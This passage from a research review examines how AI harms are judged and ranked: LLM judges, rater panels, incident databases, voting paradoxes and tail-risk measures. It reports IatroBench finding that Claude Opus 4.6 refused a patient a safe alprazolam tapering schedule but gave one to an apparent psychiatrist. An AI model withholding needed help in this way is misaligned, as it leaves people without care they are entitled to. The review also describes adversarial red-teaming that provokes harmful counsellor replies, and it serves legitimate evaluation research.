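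The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.64. The models used the top rating about a third as often as people did, and their ratings were 0.11 points lower overall. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because an average of eight people's ratings is imprecise. If only 70% (an invented figure) of the variation in those averages reflected real differences between associations, the models' correlation with a perfectly measured average would be about 0.76.

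Noise doesn't explain the differences between traits well, though. Models gave lower ratings than people did to stereotypes about age, marital status, political views, education, employment, income, religion, immigration status and living in a city or the countryside. The differences ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 points. They gave higher ratings than people did to stereotypes about gender (by 0.12) and what the study calls gender alignment (by 0.15). These averages cover every group within a trait, so they don't show whether models treat, say, Muslims and Christians differently.

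These differences are small on a five-point scale, but they could matter to an evaluator who uses a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, for example, a stereotype about income that people rate at 4.2 would not be counted if models rated it 0.3 points lower.

The pattern was similar for American, European and Chinese models once Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for how strict each one was overall. They point out that research on AI fairness has historically concentrated on gender, which is a plausible explanation, though the study doesn't test it.

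The results also depend on who was on the panel. About 90% of the raters were White, and all were in the UK. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because raters from very different cultures would disagree more, and they treat its ratings as one reference point rather than the moral truth. A panel in India or Brazil might well have rated religion or income differently, which would change the list of traits that models appear to underrate.

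### Harm from withholding help

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a medical evaluation needs judges that notice when an answer leaves out something the patient needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether judges do this, using 60 medical scenarios written by Gringras, a physician. In most of them, a cautious model might refuse to give the right answer.

In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and a new one can't see them for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist.

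Two LLM judges scored omission harm from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash used a general scoring guide. Claude Opus 4.6 used a checklist of six to eight critical actions that Gringras had written for each scenario. It marked each action as done, partly done or missed before giving a score.

767 answers received scores from both judges. Opus found at least some omission harm in 551 of them, but Gemini gave 477 of those (86.6%) a zero for omission harm. In the alprazolam case, Gemini gave a zero to all ten answers from Opus, whether or not they included a schedule.

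Much of the fault for Gemini missing harm from omissions seems to lie in its scoring guide. Gringras and a second physician also scored 100 answers with the guide, and each agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The guide caps the score at 1 if an answer offers at least one practical way forward, and sending the patient to an emergency department counts as one. A better model would probably give similar scores with the same guide.

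The 86.6% measures disagreement between two LLM judges with different instructions, not the rate of missed harm, and nobody has properly checked the judge that found more harm. Gringras had planned to compare Opus's checklist scores with physicians' scores, but only seven answers have both. On those seven, Opus's scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. But the physicians used Gemini's guide, so the comparison doesn't settle which score is closer to the truth. Gringras acknowledges that people more worried about patients treating themselves may want to discount the omission scores.

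The choice of judge can change which model looks worst. This table shows how much more omission harm each judge found in answers to patients than in answers to doctors:

| Model tested | Opus with checklist | Gemini with general guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 | +0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.38 | +0.83 |

When Opus is the judge, Opus appears to withhold more from patients than Llama 4 does. When Gemini is the judge, Opus treats the two groups almost the same, while Llama 4 shows a large gap. The judges scored partly different sets of answers, which may explain some of this. Both judges' scores show an average gap across five models (0.38 and 0.22), so the overall gap is better supported than the comparison between models. Gringras designed the scenarios to make caution conflict with medical need, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to ordinary medical questions.

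### Minor errors and real incidents

An LLM judge can agree with people fairly well overall and still misjudge a whole category of error. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this with image descriptions in Chinese. Each description contained one mistake about a person's age, gender, clothing colour or type of clothing. Twenty-five university students and four models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100.

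The students gave gender errors the lowest scores, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also scored gender errors lowest, but they rated colour errors as milder than age errors, scoring them one to four points higher on average, whereas the students scored them 16 points lower. Only Doubao, ByteDance's model, matched the students' order, though it separated the kinds of error less clearly than they did.

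DeepSeek-V3 misplaced colour errors, but its scores correlated most strongly with the students' (0.78 when both judged from text alone). Someone who looked only at that correlation would probably have approved it as a judge.

The study used only eight images in its main experiment, its models are now old, and errors such as a wrong shirt colour rarely cause harm. The human ranking also varies between studies, since crowd workers in an earlier one ranked colour errors above gender errors. Sun and colleagues suggest that people judge colour errors harshly because the brain processes colour separately from other features, but they didn't test this.

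MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate harm that has already occurred. The model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories are based on an existing taxonomy. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

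According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. An article with the details is forthcoming. The strength of this result depends on how well the experts agree and how MIT measured agreement. Suppose an incident causes only financial harm. Two raters who disagree about how bad it was will still agree that the other 12 categories are negligible, so their raw agreement across all 13 categories is 12 out of 13, or 92%. A measure that corrects for chance would be more informative, as would separate figures for each category and for the most severe incidents.

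The project acknowledges other limits. The reports vary in quality, and voluntary reporting biases the sample. The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to confirm them by other means.

### When one model does several jobs

If a language model fails to recognize some kind of harm, it damages an evaluation more as it takes on more of the work. If it both writes the tests and judges the results, it won't propose cases of that harm and will score any that occur as harmless, so the final report will show no problem. If the system under test is the same model or a close relative, it may also be especially likely to cause the harm.

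*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests AI counsellors using GPT-4o mini as both client and judge. GPT-4o mini plays the client, rewrites the client's lines to provoke worse behaviour from the counsellor, and rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 5. The rewriting stops when GPT-4o mini rates a conversation 2 or higher, or after five tries. If GPT-4o mini rates some kind of harm as 1 however bad it gets, nothing steers the rewriting towards worse examples.

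Repeated attempts can also exaggerate harm. If the judge wrongly gives a 2 to one in ten harmless conversations, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4o mini's ratings and those of human annotators. This is reassuring about the conversations they checked, but it isn't evidence about harms that the search never produced.

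StereoTales provides some evidence that a model's failures as a writer and as a judge overlap. Education, employment and income were among the traits behind most of the harmful associations in the stories, and also among those where models rated harm lower than the panel did. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that asking a model to check its own output is a fragile safeguard against these stereotypes.

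However, self-grading doesn't always flatter a model. In IatroBench, Opus's grades of its own answers showed a much larger gap between patients and doctors than Gemini's grades did. The objection is a reason to check for shared blind spots, but it doesn't show that every evaluation with an LLM judge is unreliable.

### Panels, human ratings and written rubrics

One remedy is to use several judges. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five open models score 2,849 answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on each of seven kinds of harm. It then took the models' median score for each kind and flagged an answer as critical if any median reached 0.4.

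The judges had strong and different biases. Gemma3-27B gave about twice the panel's average score for social harm, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave only 40% of the average for informational harm, such as false medical facts. Using the median of the five scores limits the effect of one unusual judge. In one case, Ministral-14B scored an answer 0.3 for informational harm and the other four judges scored it at least 0.5. The median was 0.6, so the panel flagged the answer.

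But taking the median also discounts a single judge that is right. Nemotron-30B's scores for privacy harm were more than twice the panel's average, yet privacy led to only one flag in the set. Nemotron may have overrated the harm, or the other four judges may have underrated it. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no physicians' ratings to settle this, and they note that one of their examples of a critical answer may be a false alarm. The panel was also not fully independent, because one of the judges, Ministral, had written all the answers, and it scored them the most leniently.

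An evaluator can find biases like these by comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings, and can then correct for them, but each kind of harm needs its own correction. Adding 0.11 to every model rating in StereoTales would remove the average difference from the UK panel, but the ratings for gender stereotypes would be 0.23 points too high, and those for the most underrated trait would still be 0.20 too low. An evaluator therefore needs enough human ratings in every category, which reduces the saving from using a model.

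Written rubrics define what an LLM judge should count as harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably nearly 20 methods of scoring answers to dangerous requests ranked harmful answers above harmless ones. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. LLM judges tended to overrate the harm of answers in which a model agreed to help but gave no useful information, even when the judges were instructed to treat such answers as harmless.

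Two much older metrics, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than the LLM judges. They compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, so an evaluator needs an example of the harmful answer in advance and won't have one when looking for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

An LLM judge improved when Yang and colleagues gave it more detailed criteria, under which an answer is harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. They had built their test around the same three criteria, so some improvement was to be expected.

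IatroBench shows that a rubric can also cause the problem, but people can read a rubric. Gringras could identify the rule that capped the omission scores, whereas nobody can tell what in a model's training makes it rate income stereotypes as mild. Gringras recommends dropping that rule and scoring omissions against the checklist. This replaces a vague question about how harmful an omission is with simpler ones, such as whether the answer included a schedule for reducing the dose. Whoever writes the checklist still decides what matters, but other doctors can see and dispute those decisions.

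### What agreement between judges shows

Model judges may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate judges may therefore be less independent of one another.

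Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as reliable as 1.7 independent judges, according to the formula given earlier for panels of experts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge. Judges of both kinds agreed with one another more than with human labels, and their errors were correlated. The data can't distinguish between several possible causes: the judges' shared training, their overly literal reading of the rubric, their reluctance to give top marks, or the human raters' use of unwritten conventions.

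IatroBench shows stronger signs that training affects how models judge. When several judges used the same scoring guide, Google's two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), while Gemini 3 Flash and Opus agreed only weakly (0.20). Accuracy alone would be unlikely to make agreement depend so much on which company made the judge. Evaluators can reduce this kind of bias by using judges from different companies, but that wouldn't help much with the bias in StereoTales, which models from different companies and regions shared.

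A model judge can agree with people and still be wrong. The physicians in IatroBench may have agreed with Gemini because they were all using the same flawed guide. An evaluator can test whether scores depend mainly on the model or on the instructions by giving several judges the same guide, and then giving one judge several different guides. Showing which scores are right requires outside evidence, such as what happened to patients.

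People should also check a random sample of the answers that every judge rated as harmless. If all the judges miss the same kind of failure, evaluators who review only the answers the judges disagree on, to save time, will miss it too.

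## Whose priorities the rankings express

When researchers check an LLM judge against human ratings, they first have to decide whose ratings to use. Every other way of ranking harms involves the same choice, because each relies on some people's attention or judgement and leaves out everyone else's.

| Source of the ranking | Whose views count | Whose views are mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | People who look a topic up | People who have never heard of it |
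| Expert panels | Specialists, mostly in North America and Europe | People outside the field |
| Documents that come with AI models | Developers | Users |
| Incident databases | Journalists and people who submit reports | Victims whose stories never reach the news |
| Paid raters | Adults on crowd-work sites, often in one country | Children and people in other countries |

### Developers, researchers and the news

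*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms that have already happened. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that people publish alongside AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks are 967 entries from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the harms are 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

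Few developers describe risks. Of 461,181 model cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because developers hadn't filled in the site's template. After removing copies, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks and merged similar ones by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

They then sorted all three sources into the same seven categories. For developers, they used all 37,401 mentions of a risk, copies included.

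| | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failures and bias | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Governance, society and environment | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The first row combines two categories, and the researchers' figure there is what the other five leave over.)

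Developers mostly write about technical faults and bias. Researchers pay much more attention to the last three rows, which account for only 14% of incidents, more than half of them in privacy and security. Rao and colleagues say that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents and that developers and researchers both neglect them. The two categories are the largest share only when combined (35%), since bias is the largest single category, at 27%.

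The neglect is clear for developers, who devote 14% of their mentions to the pair. One card for a video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk without mentioning the scams they make possible. Researchers devote 23% to the pair, and part of their gap may come from labelling, because people sorted the researchers' risks and GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it assigned 32 to malicious use that people had put elsewhere. Those 32 would raise the researchers' share for malicious use by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between researchers and incidents in that category is only 5. The net effect could be smaller, since GPT-4o may also have moved some risks out of malicious use.

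These shares don't measure how worried anyone is. A developer who uploads a small translation model has good reason to mention bad translations but little reason to mention the concentration of economic power. Researchers' lists usually give each risk one entry, no matter how serious it is. Copying also inflates the shares for some of the developers' concerns, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates.

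### How a harm gets into an incident database

The AI Incident Database depends on news coverage and on volunteers who submit it, so its contents partly reflect what journalists and volunteers find interesting. It is therefore not a neutral standard for judging the other two lists, even though its incidents really happened.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages that a harm has to pass to enter an incident database. Somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI caused it, and record it. The record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a chatbot's shocking answer has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a slower, less visible harm has a 50% chance. The first gets into the database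 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the second 1.6% (0.5⁶). If the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many of the first.

Incident databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with victims who speak English and have the means to complain. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and that nearly all the reports are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of incidents in the AIAAIC repository came from the US, compared with 5.9% from China. Large companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US regulators, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

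Slow harms are especially hard to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that each was described by a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none included a child's own account. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a single event that leads to a news story.

The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. According to the paper, underreporting is probably by far the larger problem.

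All this makes the 4% share for governance, society and the environment look too low. Rao and colleagues accept that such harms take longer to appear and get less coverage, and they think researchers are right to pay attention to them. It is harder to tell whether the figure for malicious use is too high or too low. Deepfake scams are newsworthy, but many victims are probably too embarrassed to talk about them or never learn that AI was involved. An evaluator who adjusted a test to match the incident figures would give more weight to newsworthy harms.

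### Why raters disagree

Paid raters supply many of the labels in safety benchmarks. StereoTales used a panel from one country to limit disagreement, but people within a single country also disagree a good deal.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied why. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a DeepSeek model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. From the resulting 62,612 requests, they selected 150, most of them borderline. One asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in connection with self-harm, a question that could come from a researcher or from somebody in danger. A hundred people in the US rated all 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

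The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. Raters' own traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Ratings were higher among people who had experienced more abuse online or who used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, although race, sexual orientation and politics slightly changed how strongly raters reacted to harm to children.

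Who does the rating still matters, because people differ from one another in consistent ways that education, politics and the other traits capture poorly. Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict each person's ratings. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 25 points on average when it learned from the panel's average ratings of 100 requests, and by about 20 when it learned from the person's own ratings of the same requests. Some of the consistent differences between people may only be in how they use the scale, since someone who rates everything highly is easy to predict from their past ratings. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a panel with the right mix of ages and political parties has the right mix of views about harm.

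The sample was small, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose contentious requests, so the results exaggerate how much people would disagree about ordinary ones. They also had people rate requests rather than answers, so the ratings don't show what raters would think of a model's answers.

Raters may also miss harm because they don't know who is asking. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from three models to common questions about health and money. They had professionals in those fields invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness or isolation. An LLM judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a description of the client. For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge knew their circumstances. Adding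 such details to the question itself narrowed the gap between the two ratings but did not eliminate it.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against people's, and a judge given a description of a client's many problems may mark an answer down too readily, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is still believable, because advice to skip a bill and pay it next month is much riskier for someone with no savings. But the vulnerable clients were invented, so even in this study no vulnerable person judged the advice.

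### What the public worries about

Opinion polls reach people whom expert panels and incident reports are unlikely to include. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap varied with the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option.

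Worry about human extinction from AI is common among the general public, not just specialists. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Many of the same people must also worry about everyday harm, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

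However, the survival question doesn't show how people would rank the two. Someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or think it is likely. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. The closest it came to a ranking was to ask which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or AI agents doing so by themselves (33%).

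Views also differ between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of adults in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew's result for Brazil doesn't fit Ipsos' regional pattern, perhaps because Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, while Pew asked about AI in daily life.

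An evaluator can't turn these results into importance weights, because general attitudes to AI don't show how much worse people think one harm is than another. But the polls make it hard to justify claiming to know what "the public" wants from an evaluation without asking, especially if the model has users in both Greece and South Korea.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose that an evaluator did ask people to rank three harms, and that they fell into three groups (these figures are invented):

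| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (40%) | Fraud | Privacy loss | Mass-casualty misuse |
| Group B (35%) | Privacy loss | Mass-casualty misuse | Fraud |
| Group C (25%) | Mass-casualty misuse | Fraud | Privacy loss |

Groups A and C, 65% of the total, rank fraud above privacy loss. Groups A and B, 75%, rank privacy loss above mass-casualty misuse. Groups B and C, 60%, rank mass-casualty misuse above fraud. Whichever harm the evaluator ranks first, a majority would rank another above it.

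The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty goes well beyond this case. Voting on two harms at a time doesn't help, because the harm that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If people choose between fraud and privacy loss and then compare the winner with mass-casualty misuse, misuse wins. If they start with privacy loss and misuse, fraud wins.

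The evaluator could count only first choices, which would put fraud first with 40%. Another option is a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Privacy loss would then come first with 110 points per 100 people, followed by fraud with 105 and misuse with 85. Kempermann and colleagues used this method to combine professionals' views on which facts about a client matter most.

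A third option is to let people express how strongly they feel and average the answers. Suppose that everyone divides 100 points among the three harms:

| | Fraud | Privacy loss | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Group C | 6 | 4 | 90 |
| Average, weighted by group size | 28.5 | 32.75 | 38.75 |

The average puts mass-casualty misuse first, privacy loss second and fraud third, an order that no group chose. Each of the three methods has now ranked a different failure first, even though the people were the same.

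Counting first choices ignores everything else people said. A Borda count treats Group C's overwhelming concern about misuse the same as a slight preference, and its result depends on how the evaluator divides the harms. If the evaluator split misuse into biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and everyone ranked the three consecutively in that order, biological misuse would come first with 285 points, ahead of privacy loss with 260, even though nobody had changed their mind. Averaging takes strength of feeling into account, but people can gain influence by exaggerating. The fixed budget of 100 points limits this. On a scale with no upper limit, a small group could decide the result by writing down an enormous number.

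Cycles don't always occur. If Group C ranked privacy loss second instead of third, majorities would rank it above both other harms. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities can't form a cycle if the options can be placed along a single line, for example from everyday to catastrophic harms, so that each person's ranking falls in either direction from their first choice. In the original example, only Group C breaks that pattern. It isn't clear how often people's real rankings of AI harms break it. The PluriHarms ratings could provide a first test, since every rater scored every request.

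Under a veto, the people exposed to each harm set a maximum failure rate for it, and a model that exceeds any of these limits fails. Nobody has to agree on a ranking, and small groups that would lose every vote are protected. But a very strict limit on fraud may lead the model to refuse harmless questions about banking, which would hurt other users. If every group sets a strict limit, it's possible that no model might pass. And since everybody is exposed to mass-casualty misuse, we can't use exposure to decide who should set that limit. A veto seems best suited to harms that fall on an identifiable minority, such as disabled job applicants whom a hiring system might wrongly reject.

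### Experts and the people affected

Specialists and affected people both have a claim to set the weights, but specialists tend to know more about prevalence and failure rates, and affected people more about severity. For example, a bank's fraud team knows better than any one customer how often criminals clone voices and how often it works, but someone who lost their savings that way knows better how it feels to stop trusting phone calls from their own children.

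Severity depends partly on facts, such as how many victims recover, and a researcher who has followed thousands of victims may know more about that than any one of them. Affected people may also rank their own problem too highly, as specialists may with problems in their own field. But specialists who rate severity without hearing from anyone affected can easily miss consequences that don't appear in their data.

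Some affected people can't take part, including small children, the dead and people not yet born. This is a particular problem for mass-casualty harms, which have few or no victims to consult. For these harms, it is probably right to ask the general public how bad the outcome would be and have specialists estimate how likely it is.

Participatory methods try to bring people outside the field into these decisions before a system is built. In *ECHO* (2025), Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali had participants read short scenarios about biased AI systems for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. The scenarios covered five kinds of bias, including training data that leaves out part of the population. For each scenario, participants chose from a list up to two harms to one party, such as a patient, a marginalised group of patients, the developer or the hospital. The researchers arranged the answers in a grid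 with the parties as rows and the biases as columns.

Worse health was the most common choice for patients, or tied for most common, under all five biases. For job applicants, the most common choice was usually a lost opportunity. These answers aren't surprising, but the grid links each one to a design decision, so a developer can see who might be harmed by poorly chosen training data while there is still time to change it.

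The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and similar subjects, and Tantalaki and colleagues pooled their answers with ChatGPT-4's. Some of the students had presumably been patients or applied for jobs, but nobody recruited them for that reason. They also chose from a list that researchers had written. The list left out harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to one design decision, and incident databases tend to miss the same harms.

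Each scenario got only about 16 answers. If half the participants chose a harm, the true share among similar students could be from about 25% to 75%.

ECHO's main grid also shows only the harms that at least half of the participants chose, or the most common ones if none reached half. If one participant in ten is disabled, a harm that only disabled people would notice has almost no chance of appearing. Tantalaki and colleagues also publish the full counts and recommend that future studies recruit people who actually hold each role. Those studies could report each group's answers separately, so that voting or averaging doesn't hide a minority's concerns.

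## Why rare, severe failures are hard to score

Even if everyone agreed to weight a failure very heavily, it might not affect a model's score. Suppose a chatbot gives lethal advice once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including an example. In the other 99% of tests, the observed failure rate is zero, so the failure adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight.

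A score can understate a rare, severe failure because the formula gives it too little weight or because the test is too small to detect it. A better formula can fix only the first problem. If the test is too small, giving the failure more weight makes the score more misleading, because the model gets more credit for a clean result that almost any model would have achieved.

### How averages hide the worst cases

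An average can't distinguish many small harms from a few large ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and a judge scores the harm in every answer from 0 to 100. All of Model A's answers score 2. Model B scores 0 on 95 questions and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 on the other five. Both models average 2, but most people would rather use Model A.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, separates them. At the 95% level, it is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. If $L$ is the harm score and $\text{VaR}_{95}$ is the score at which the worst 5% begins, then

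$$\text{CVaR}_{95} = \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid L \ge \text{VaR}_{95}\right]$$

Model A's value is 2, and Model B's is (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 100)/5 = 40.

This is still an average, but over fewer answers. Five answers that each score 40 would also average 40, although none is as bad as Model B's worst. In a test with 10,000 questions, the worst 5% is 500 answers, so one answer that scores 100 adds at most 0.2 to the average. An evaluator can average the worst 0.1% instead, but the result then depends on only ten answers and will vary more from one test to the next.

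Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used conditional value at risk to compare 11 models, most of them now outdated, on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three LLM judges rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four ratings $h_1$ to $h_4$ into one risk score, leaving aside a tiny constant:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log(1 - h_i)$$

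They then calculated each model's average score and the mean of its worst 5%, which is about 45 answers. These are five of the models:

| Model | Average risk | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same average, and their worst cases differ by only 8%. Among all pairs whose averages are within 10% of each other, the largest worst-case difference is 13%. The 11 models rank in the same order on both measures, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places.

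The formula may be part of the reason. It uses a logarithm that gives high ratings extra weight, so a rating of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score and a rating of 0.99 adds 4.6. Because the average already emphasizes severe answers, a worst-case measure adds less information. The judges also included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked safest, although the judges weren't told which model had written each answer.

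Looking at the worst cases made more difference to which kind of harm seemed most serious. Unreliable information had the highest average for every model, but for several models the worst cases of bias were more severe. A developer who looked only at averages might therefore work on the wrong problem.

Abhishek and colleagues recommend using the measure to exclude models that score above a chosen limit, and treating models as tied if their margins of error overlap. That seems more sensible than ranking models by small differences. However, the worst 5% of test prompts may be very different from the worst 5% of real conversations.

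### Adding real-world prevalence

Yu and colleagues show how to bring real use into the calculation. They took published refusal rates for 20 models on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They then looked up how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and calculated

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

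Claude 3 Sonnet failed to refuse 17% of requests for sexual content and 15% of those involving violence or extremism, so its scores on the two topics are similar. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries, and violence or extremism only 0.79%. Together, these rates imply that the model would fail almost nine times as often on sexual content, with about 1,030 failures per 100,000 queries compared with about 120 for violence or extremism.

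The main text of the review describes this as a tenfold difference between systems with similar scores. In the worked example, though, the gap is between two kinds of harm in the same model. Yu and colleagues also say that the method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within each kind of harm, because the calculation multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. Adding up the kinds can change the ranking, as their figures for two other models show:

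| | Share of queries | Claude 3 Opus, failure rate | Llama 3 8B, failure rate | Claude 3 Opus, failures per 100,000 queries | Llama 3 8B, failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% | 13 | 25 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% | 136 | 164 |
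| Average or total | | 14.9% | 17.1% | 2,000 | 1,368 |

Claude has the lower average failure rate, but Llama has fewer failures in total because sexual content is so common. Llama also fails on self-harm more than four times as often as Claude. As with the invented Models X and Y, this barely affects the total, because self-harm is rare and failures are weighted by prevalence but not severity. Claude is the better choice only if one self-harm failure is worse than about 163 other failures.

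These numbers are rough because people who let researchers publish their chats may not be typical users, and answering a request for sexual content often does no harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling problem and present the calculation as an illustration.

They also add severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot service each year. They multiply five rough figures:

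- a 1% failure rate when users try to get around the model's safeguards
- a 1% share of queries that make such an attempt
- a 1 in 1,000 chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit
- about 3 million queries a year
- a typical court award of about $32,000

The result is about $10,000 a year. But an expected loss depends on the mean award, and a few huge awards can pull the mean far above the typical one. The reported spread, two standard deviations either side of the middle on a logarithmic scale, runs from about $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the mean is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected loss exceeds $100,000. A calculation that includes severity can therefore still understate the worst cases.

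### What a clean result proves

All these calculations start from an observed failure rate, which is often zero for the most severe harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much finding no failures should change anyone's mind.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under elevated risk, it fails on a share $p_u$ of prompts, and under acceptable risk, on a smaller share $p_s$. If prompts are independent, a model with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

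$$\Lambda = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this number gives the new odds. A value of 1 means the result is no evidence, and values closer to zero are stronger evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose elevated risk means failing on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable risk means failing on 0.05%. The riskier model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a perfect score is 0.594/0.771 = 0.77. Someone who thought the two risk levels equally likely before the test should, after seeing a perfect score, lower their estimate of the chance of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%.

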